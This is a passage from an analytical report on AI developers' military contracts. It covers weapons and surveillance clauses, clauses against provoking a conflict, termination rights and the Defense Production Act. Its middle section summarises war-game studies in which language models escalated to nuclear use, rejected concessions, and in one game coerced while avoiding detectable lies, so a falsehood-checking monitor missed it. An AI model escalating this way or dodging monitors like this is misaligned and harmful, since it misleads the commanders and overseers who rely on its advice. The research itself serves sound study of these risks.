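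Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do certain defensive systems that protect a base or a crewed vessel from a sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. The directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably does not cover a language model that only suggests targets to an analyst, but it probably would if the same model were connected to a weapon's controls.

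Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revised directive in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised the directive for loopholes and noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Outsiders can also do little to check compliance, because Pentagon officials declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review.

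OpenAI's contract clause is weaker than the company's summary of it. OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its limits. In the contract, the Pentagon agrees not to let the system independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause would not seem to stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct a weapon that attacks without further human control if senior officials have properly approved that weapon. The contract also requires rigorous testing before deployment, but the directive already requires that. OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment would prevent such a use anyway, but this is a claim about the technology and does not extend what the clause forbids.

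Anthropic's limit would forbid the same weapon even after the tests and approvals. Its weak point is the word "entirely" in Amodei's definition, since a system still has a human in the loop if an operator approves each target within a second or two. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to address this. The group argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think may become a rubber stamp, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

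Google's reported clause covers more than OpenAI's, but its wording is weaker. It covers autonomous weapons "including target selection", which comes before an attack. But the parties agree only that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such work without "appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should not" normally expresses a recommendation rather than a duty, which would normally be written as "shall not". Under the reported terms, the Pentagon would also decide what oversight and control is "appropriate".

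Google has also limited its weapons work by withdrawing from a project. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that the company withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google didn't need the Pentagon's agreement to withdraw, and no later change in policy can undo the withdrawal. However, withdrawing does not limit what the military does with the general-purpose models that Google supplies for classified work.

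According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or left less room for human judgment.

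Revising the directive would not affect Anthropic's limit, which never referred to it. The effect on OpenAI's contract is harder to judge. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen them. The published clause on testing supports this, since it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished part of the contract may supply one.

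### High-stakes decisions and law enforcement

OpenAI also rules out "high-stakes automated decisions", a limit that Anthropic did not insist on in its Pentagon terms. OpenAI's example is "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. But the contract forbids the system only from taking over decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing rules. The published clause leaves the Pentagon free to automate any decision that no rule requires a person to approve.

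The clause on law enforcement follows the same pattern. The Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That 1878 act restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law. Congress has made exceptions to it and could make more. The Pentagon could then use OpenAI's models under the new exceptions, unless the contract does hold it to the law as it stands now.

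### Bought location data under each text

The differences are clearer for surveillance, because US law leaves a large gap. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. According to Amodei, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that this raises privacy concerns.

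In a hypothetical case, a Pentagon office buys a year of location records covering several million Americans. It asks a language model to work out where each person lives and works, whom they meet and which places of worship they visit. The office's lawyers have approved both the purchase and the analysis.

A plain any-lawful-use clause would let the office proceed. The developer could object only by arguing that the analysis was unlawful, and the government's lawyers have already concluded that it is lawful. The same would apply to xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon if their contracts contain only the reported "any lawful purpose" language.

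Anthropic's public policy would forbid the analysis. It bans tracking people without their consent "through analysis of previously collected data", so the ban applies even though somebody else collected the records. The office could still ask for anonymous totals, such as how many phones pass a junction each day, because the policy allows aggregated analysis.

The limit in Anthropic's Pentagon terms was almost certainly meant to cover the analysis of bought data too. Amodei used such purchases to explain what the company feared. But the phrase quoted in court, "mass surveillance of Americans", does not mention bought data. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that studying records the government lawfully owns is analysis and not surveillance. That argument seems weak when the aim is to reconstruct the private lives of millions of people, but a definition in the contract would have settled the matter.

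OpenAI's first published wording would probably have let the office go ahead. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance laws. The office could have argued that openly sold records are not private, or that its internal rules count as constraints. The contract also required the Pentagon to follow its own directives, which call for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. That might have stopped an office without one, but not an office that claimed to be looking for foreign spies.

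The amendment of 2 March seems to close this gap. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On a natural reading, this forbids the office to run its analysis. The Pentagon would also find it hard to argue later that the clause excludes bought data, because it agreed in writing that such data is covered. For this example, the amendment is more explicit than any of the publicly known terms Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

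The contract's wording still leaves room for dispute. Tillipman points to the word "intentionally" in the main prohibition and to its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". If the office asked instead for every phone that visited a certain foreign embassy, and the answer included the movements of thousands of Americans, it could say that it was looking for foreign agents and collected the rest unintentionally. Tillipman argues that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, the exception could make the prohibition ineffective. She also thinks the opening phrase is best read as leaving interpretation to the government.

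OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the offices most likely to want this analysis. But the assurance does not appear in the clauses OpenAI quoted, and it may not cover intelligence staff who work elsewhere in the armed forces.

Of the terms that mention surveillance, Google's, as reported, would restrict it the least. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" ends a clause on surveillance and weapons, and may apply to both. If it does, the office could comply by putting an officer in charge of the analysis. If it applies only to weapons, the limit on surveillance still uses the weaker "should not". Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal as "aspirational language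 with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for these purposes "without appropriate human oversight", which does not settle whether the phrase in the contract applies to surveillance.

### Does OpenAI's agreement protect more than Anthropic's?

When OpenAI announced its agreement, it claimed "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It based this claim mostly on enforcement through its safety stack, cloud-only deployment and cleared staff. It also said that other developers had reduced their safeguards. The court record partly supports the comparison, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

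Amodei rejected the claim in an internal memorandum of 27 February, which *The Information* later published. He called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his assessment needs independent support.

Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because a filter can stop misuse before it happens, while a contract claim can only come afterward. But the contract allows all lawful purposes, and the published text does not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI's claim of full discretion suggests that the block would stand, while Hegseth's January memorandum suggests that it would not.

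Altman's remarks suggest that the arrangement depends partly on goodwill. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also admitted that the deal had been "rushed", and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms after a public backlash. If OpenAI were confident that its contract let it block requests, it would have less need to hope for the government's patience, but a remark at a staff meeting is weak evidence of what the contract contains.

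OpenAI and its critics are partly comparing different things. Anthropic's weapons limit is a stronger promise because it does not depend on Pentagon policy. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is clearer about bought data. OpenAI also has control over the safety stack, which, if this works as described, gives it a better chance of noticing a breach. Neither company has published enough to show which contract would have protected more in practice.

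Axios describes Google's agreement as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. *The Information* reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it can refuse to change its filters. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* calls the language of the two deals similar, which is fair for the terms on lawful use.

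## Can a developer bar the use of its AI to provoke or widen a conflict?

A developer could write a contract that bars using its AI to provoke or widen a conflict, but none is known to have published such a term. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would not stop an army from asking a language model how to provoke a neighbour into firing first. Anthropic's public usage policy has no term on the subject. The clauses OpenAI has quoted from its Pentagon agreement cover surveillance, weapons, high-stakes decisions and law enforcement. Most military contracts are secret, so one may contain such a limit. Stanford CRFM's 2024 survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found it unclear how far developers' private contracts with distributors altered their public policies.

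### The nearest bans

Blanket bans on military work used to cover provocation without mentioning it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues noted in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against military applications. Meta's *Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models forbids "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban. But in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and defence contractors, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. As developers opened their models to the military, they replaced blanket bans with narrower ones, which no longer seem to cover provocation.

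The closest term still in force is Anthropic's ban on deceptive campaigns. It forbids fake accounts, networks of supposedly independent news sites, and hiding who paid for content meant to influence officials or the public. A provocation that relied on any of these would break the policy whatever its purpose. Anthropic also bans breaking into computer networks without the owner's permission, which would cover a cyberattack staged to draw retaliation. The ban on designing weapons helps less, because a planner can start a war with weapons the army already has.

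OpenAI's general policy forbids weapons development and "malicious or abusive cyber activity". It also forbids national security and intelligence work unless the company has reviewed and approved it, so in practice OpenAI decides what a government customer may do.

In 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions for governments, including one that let selected agencies use Claude to warn of possible military activities, "opening a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter them". The exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on the company's own risk scale. But the same analysis can be used to provoke a conflict, because an analyst who can predict what would make a neighbour mobilise its army also knows how to trigger that mobilisation.

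Anthropic's help page lists disinformation among the uses still banned for government customers, but the Pentagon may be an exception. The Pentagon's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

### Why the limit is hard to write

Whether an act is a provocation depends on its purpose and timing. A naval patrol that is normally routine can be inflammatory a week after a border clash. A developer who sees only a request to schedule the patrol cannot tell whether it is routine or provocative.

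Deterrence makes the problem worse because it works by making a rival afraid to attack, and a frightened rival may attack anyway. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed how hostility grows from harmless beginnings when leaders misread each other's intentions. In one of Payne's simulated crises, Claude described both sides as possibly "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning". A clause against every act that a rival might find provocative would forbid much ordinary defence. If the clause instead covers only acts with a hostile purpose, someone has to prove what the planner intended.

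Widening a conflict is somewhat easier to define, because outsiders can usually see when fighting has spread to another country. But a state may widen a war lawfully by joining it to defend an ally.

A planner can also split the task among several officers. One asks for a summary of how a rival's navy reacted to past patrols, another for a fuel schedule, and a third for a translation of a press release. Each request is harmless, and only the person who combines the answers knows the plan. A filter that checks requests one at a time would miss the plan, and a developer can rarely follow a whole project on a classified network.

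### The UN Charter and the crime of aggression

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. A developer's contract could forbid any use of its AI that would violate Article 2(4). A state customer could hardly object to the principle, because it is already bound by the Charter.

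Such a clause would miss many provocations because they usually stop short of force. Suppose one country floods another with insulting forgeries and the second replies with missiles. The second country has probably broken Article 2(4), because forgeries are not an armed attack that would justify self-defence. The first may have broken a separate rule against interfering in other states' affairs, but governments disagree about how that rule applies to propaganda.

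The Charter's ban on force applies to states, so a software company cannot violate it. The crime of aggression applies to individuals. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines it as planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that manifestly violates the Charter. The accused, including anyone accused of helping, must be able to control or direct a state's political or military action. A developer's chief executive would almost never meet this requirement. The United States has also not joined the court, so the court cannot try US nationals for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

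Judges have long been reluctant to treat suppliers as aggressors. Krupp and IG Farben armed and supplied Nazi Germany, but in 1948 American tribunals at Nuremberg acquitted their directors of waging aggressive war. The tribunals did convict many of them of other crimes, including plunder and the use of forced labour. A supplier may therefore be prosecuted for knowingly helping with specific war crimes, but it is unlikely to be held liable for aggression if its product helps to start a war.

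### Do language models escalate by themselves?

A ban on provocation would not stop a commander from accidentally widening a war by following a model's bad advice. Several research teams have tested whether language models tend to give such advice.

In the best-known early experiment, Rivera and colleagues put a single model in charge of eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all. They scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

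All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone. None showed a statistically significant fall in its escalation score afterwards. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every thousand actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

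Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert in 95% of the games. That figure is not the rate of nuclear use.

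However, nuclear use was also common. Claude reached battlefield nuclear strikes or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, with the opponent de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

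*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of the long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied the country and wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts, and put each one to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% and 23% of their answers, respectively. Every model recommended an actual strike in under 2% of its answers.

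The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A staff officer who asks only once could therefore get advice that the model would contradict if asked again.

### How much the set-up explains

The design of the games may cause some of the escalation. In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of each scenario. He also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, so some of the reckless play may have come from models playing that role as described.

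*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) is a starker example of the problem. In its scenario, two countries compete for a fictional resource called oranium. Only one has nuclear weapons, and the other cannot retaliate. The researchers scripted nine rounds of rising tension and asked the model to decide the tenth, in which launching is always the winning move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models launched far less often when told to reason in Japanese. This is a useful finding about language, but because launching is the correct solution to the game, the result gives little idea of how often a model would recommend a launch in a real crisis.

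The benchmark has different weaknesses. Its crisis questions leave out options such as consulting allies or sending a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

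*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) makes the most practical objection, that users can reduce escalation themselves. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and its average escalation score was 6.37. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered the score to 3.33. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, asking the model to think about de-escalation, lowered it to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

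The experiment shows that a careful user can change the results a great deal, but it covered one model, and some escalation remained even with the instruction. It also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

A less careful user can presumably make a model more likely to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models into a simulated dispute over Greenland. When the researchers framed the dispute as a chance to acquire territory by coercion, the rate of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, took coercive steps while citing legal norms and telling few detectable lies, so a monitor that checked only for false statements would have missed the escalation.

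Wording had less effect in the benchmark, where added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points. The country being advised mattered more, with models recommending nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, so such patterns may not hold for other models and questions.

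Developers therefore cannot promise much about how a model will behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that catastrophically escalate a conflict. A contract could instead require customers to test the system the way they will use it, with their own instructions and documents, and to ask important questions several times. Compliance with those duties would be easier to check than a commander's motives.

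### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to accepting this kind of limit in the case of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have each stated, in varying terms, that they will keep any nuclear launch decision under human control. The other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel, have not. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. These are political commitments, and a developer cannot sue a government for breaking one.

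A developer could, however, copy the commitment into its contract, and a government that has already made it would have little reason to refuse. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement may do this indirectly, because its clause on high-stakes decisions requires a person to approve a nuclear launch if existing rules do. Anthropic's public policy goes further and forbids ordinary customers from even planning the deployment of nuclear weapons, but its government contracts can differ.

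A rule about the final decision does not cover the work that leads up to it. A president might make the decision alone after reading warnings, forecasts and a list of options that a model had helped to write. In the benchmark, models recommended nuclear threats in up to 22% of crisis answers, much more often than they recommended strikes. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest threats so readily could make them seem normal, but they did not test whether such advice changes what people decide. A developer who wanted to cover this risk would have to ask for human review of the analysis as well as the decision.

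### A sample clause and two test cases

A clause against provocation might read:

> The customer shall not use the system to plan, prepare or carry out an action if one of the action's purposes is to make another state or an armed group use force, or to bring a new opponent into an existing armed conflict. This clause does not restrict forecasts of how others may respond, or exercises that the customer has publicly announced. Before using the system to plan a covert operation abroad, the customer shall record the operation's purpose and the response it expects, and send that record to an inspector general with power to suspend the use.

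The exception for forecasts is necessary because commanders who ask how a rival would react are less likely to start a war by accident. But it also allows someone who wants to provoke a conflict to ask the same question.

In the first case, an intelligence office wants a pretext to invade territory held by a militia. It asks a model to write posts in which invented local residents claim that soldiers have desecrated a shrine. The office hopes the militia will retaliate with rockets. The clause forbids this because one purpose of the posts is to make an armed group use force. Anthropic's public ban on fake accounts would also forbid it, and would be easier to apply because nobody would need to prove the purpose. The clause would add more if the office openly published a real recording of a general insulting the militia's religion, since that would involve no deception.

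The developer would probably not discover the plan from the requests, which might only be for help with slang and translation. The inspector general would have a better chance of discovering it from the written record. An honest record would probably stop the operation. An official could lie and write that the aim was to discredit the militia's leaders, but investigators could later compare that statement with the office's own messages. The risk of being caught in a written lie might deter some officials.

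In the second case, a navy announces an exercise near a rival's coast two weeks in advance and uses a model to schedule ships and fuel. The rival calls the exercise a provocation and puts its missiles on alert. The clause allows the exercise, which seems right in most cases, because the announcement makes the rival less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack. A stricter clause banning any action likely to provoke an armed response would force the developer to judge a dispute between two governments. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI describes itself as "not elected" and not a government oversight body, and other developers are no better placed to make that judgment.

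The exception for announced exercises also creates a loophole, since a navy could announce one in the hope that its rival will open fire. Deleting the exception would let the developer challenge such an exercise, but it would also invite disputes over honest ones. A compromise would withdraw the exception only if the customer's own records show that it wanted an armed response. That would protect most planners, although a careful one who wanted to provoke an attack would avoid recording that aim. The Pentagon would probably still object, because even this narrower clause would forbid some legal provocations.

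## Can a developer lawfully stop a military project it has joined?

A developer can lawfully stop a US military project early if its agreement gives it that right, which most standard government contracts do not. The government can end these contracts almost whenever it likes, but the contractor must usually keep working, even when it believes the government has broken the contract, and dispute the breach later. A developer can negotiate better terms, most easily in an "other transaction" agreement, but the Defense Production Act might still let the government order it to continue.

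### Who may end the contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses for each kind of contract. The standard clause for commercial products and services, which include most AI software, is FAR 52.212-4. Paragraph (l), reproduced in the Public Contracting Institute's training course *May the Clause Be With You* (2024), lets the government end all or part of the contract "for its sole convenience". The contractor must then stop work immediately and make its suppliers stop too. This right grew out of wartime buying, as a way for the government to cancel orders for goods it no longer needed once the war ended.

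FAR subpart 12.4, *Unique Requirements Regarding Terms and Conditions for Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, sets the payment rules. After a termination for convenience, the government pays for the share of the work already done and for costs that the termination caused. If the contractor defaults, the government can also terminate for cause, and it then prefers to buy a similar product elsewhere and charge the contractor for any extra cost.

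The standard clause gives the contractor no matching right to leave. A developer can ask for one, because the parties may tailor 14 of the clause's 21 terms, including both termination paragraphs, according to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018). But a contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency, has little reason to agree unless the agency badly wants the product.

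The government is rewriting the whole FAR. It published proposed rules in June and September 2026, with a final set still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The proposals would keep the government's right to terminate for convenience, as Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-007* (2026) explains. They would also give contractors 90 days, instead of one year, to submit a settlement proposal after a termination.

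### The duty to keep working during a dispute

A contractor that thinks the government has broken the contract must follow FAR 52.233-1, *Disputes*. It files a written claim with the contracting officer, the government official who rules on it first. The claim can ask for money or an interpretation of the contract, so a developer could seek a ruling that a particular use is forbidden. The officer's decision is final unless the contractor appeals or sues. Until the dispute is resolved, paragraph (i) requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" and comply with the officer's decisions.

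Tribunals generally treat a contractor's refusal to follow those decisions as abandonment or repudiation of the contract, according to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*.

This duty may not cover every dispute. The basic version of paragraph (i) covers only disputes "arising under the contract", which FAR 33.213, *Obligation to continue performance*, defines as claims that another clause of the contract can resolve. If a contract forbids a use but provides no remedy, a developer could argue that its claim only relates to the contract, so the duty to keep working does not apply. An agency can prevent this argument by choosing an alternate version of the clause that covers both kinds of claim. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that one of the June proposals would make the wider duty standard.

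Courts have also excused contractors who stopped work after a serious enough breach by the government. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, did so for a painting contractor in *Malone v. United States* (1988). But a developer that relies on this rule has to stop work first and find out much later whether a judge considers the breach serious enough.

If the developer keeps working and wins its claim, it will usually get money. That may be a poor remedy, because the government has been paying for the model and the developer may have lost very little that a court can measure. The government may also try to limit what it owes by arguing that its conduct amounted to a termination for convenience. According to Wifcon, it did so in *JKB Solutions v. United States*, a dispute over unpaid services. A court order to stop the forbidden use is much harder to get than money. Federal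 law (28 U.S.C. 1498) also generally limits patent and copyright owners to compensation when the government uses their work without permission.

### How the answer changes with the type of contract

A commercial purchase protects the developer's use restrictions better than its ability to leave. The vendor's usage policy is normally the starting point for the terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. The government cannot later delete a restriction on its own, because FAR 52.212-4 requires both parties to agree to changes in writing (reproduced in SamSearch, 2026).

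But a usage policy that lets a vendor cut off a customer for violating it may not be enforceable against the government. In a 2021 rule, the Environmental Protection Agency explained that such terms conflict with the Contract Disputes Act, the 1978 law behind the disputes process. The General Services Administration (GSA) uses its *Contract Terms and Conditions* for its own commercial contracts. Clause 552.212-4(w)(1)(iv) bars a supplier from ending or suspending the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes the agency is in breach must keep performing while it pursues its claim.

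The exception for exits "allowed by this contract" could cover a right to leave for any reason after, say, 90 days' notice. The developer would not have to prove a breach, which leaves less for the disputes process to decide, so this right may be easier to enforce than a right to terminate for misuse. The GSA's draft AI clause might rule it out, because the draft, as quoted by the website Cloud Publica, would give the government an "irrevocable" licence for the length of the contract.

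An other transaction agreement gives both sides more freedom to set their own terms. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, as Tillipman points out, so the parties have only the termination rights and dispute procedures they negotiate. A developer could obtain an immediate right to suspend service, or it could give up any right to leave. If the agreement does not cover suspension or termination, ordinary contract principles would probably let the developer stop after a serious breach, but not because it disapproves of a use the agreement does not prohibit.

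When a prime contractor supplies the model, the developer's rights come mainly from its private agreement with that firm. This agreement may allow the developer to suspend service quickly, and the FAR disputes clause does not normally bind a subcontractor directly. But the developer usually cannot sue the government, because the two have no contract. The prime contractor still owes the government full performance, so a careful one will require the developer to promise not to stop supply during a dispute. The GSA terms also apply to a "supplier or licensor", so selling through another company does not always avoid them.

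### OpenAI's statement that it could terminate

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". Many private contracts allow this, but under a standard FAR contract OpenAI would normally have to keep working while it pursued its claim.

The statement could still be right if this agreement is an other transaction agreement, because OpenAI could then have negotiated the right the statement describes. Washington Technology notes that the scope of any such right depends on the provisions for notice, time to correct a breach and dispute resolution, none of which OpenAI has disclosed. A right to terminate only after the government has had 60 days to correct the problem would be much weaker than a right to terminate immediately.

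A violation may also be hard to prove, because many of OpenAI's published limits refer to existing law. OpenAI generally could not sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that an unlawful search broke its agreement. It would then have to show that the search was unlawful, and government lawyers would probably have approved it. Anthropic's flat prohibitions would have required proof only of what the Pentagon did. OpenAI's right to terminate is therefore likely to be most useful against clear violations that the government does not seriously defend, which are probably the least common kind.

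### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Even if a developer leaves a military project lawfully, the government might order it to return. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses what such an order could require.

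The government most often uses the Act to issue priority orders, which require a firm to fill defence orders before its other work. An AI developer would have to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product that everyone else buys. The Act also lets the president require firms to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. Presidents used these wider powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but courts have rarely tested them.

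The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a firm reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the department directs otherwise. Both grounds for rejection matter if the government demands a model without the developer's use restrictions. The government would argue that it is asking for the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. The developer would answer that the restrictions are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favours the government. A developer that already relaxes its rules for some government customers would find it harder to call any one set of restrictions its established terms.

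An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress had meant to make firms supply products they do not ordinarily make, it would have said so clearly. Some agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. A court would also have to consider whether forced retraining violates the developer's freedom of speech, which is an open question for AI models.

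The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the government that power. The comparison helps developers only a little, because the FBI relied on a much weaker statute. Dodge, an expert quoted by Courthouse News, says the government has never used the Act to compel a product that its maker considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Either order would therefore be new, but not necessarily unlawful.

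Defying an order can be a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. Even without an order, the threat of one may be enough to keep a developer from stopping a project. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any order after that would require Congress to renew the Act.

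### Microsoft in Israel and Starlink near Crimea

Two companies have refused service to foreign armed forces in cases that US procurement rules did not govern. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

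Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians and so gave it a clear right to act. It said it had found the evidence in its own business records, without looking at the customer's content. Microsoft discovered the problem only after journalists did. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

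The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the decision would not harm military operations. Microsoft ended its own part in the programme but continued its other work for the Israeli defence ministry, including cybersecurity, which showed that a supplier can withdraw specific services without dropping the customer entirely.

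In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea and expected to control them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because he feared a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk thus refused to extend a service, though people often describe him as withdrawing one.

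According to Isaacson, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Ukraine attacked ships at Sevastopol with naval drones the following month, so the refusal only delayed this kind of attack. A Ukrainian presidential adviser later accused Musk of letting the fleet keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. The Pentagon did not confirm a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023, and no publicly known US defence contract required SpaceX to provide the coverage.

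Commanders have good reason to worry about the Starlink case, in which one executive decided within hours whether an operation could go ahead. Unit 8200, by contrast, had weeks to move its data. This spared the military an abrupt loss but also reduced the effect of the company's decision on the use it objected to.

### A forbidden use in month five

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a Pentagon office for 24 months at a fixed price of $2 million a month. The contract forbids using the model to track people inside the United States. In month five, an engineer learns that the office has begun doing this. The developer asks the office to stop, but its lawyers reply that the work is lawful and that the restriction does not cover it.

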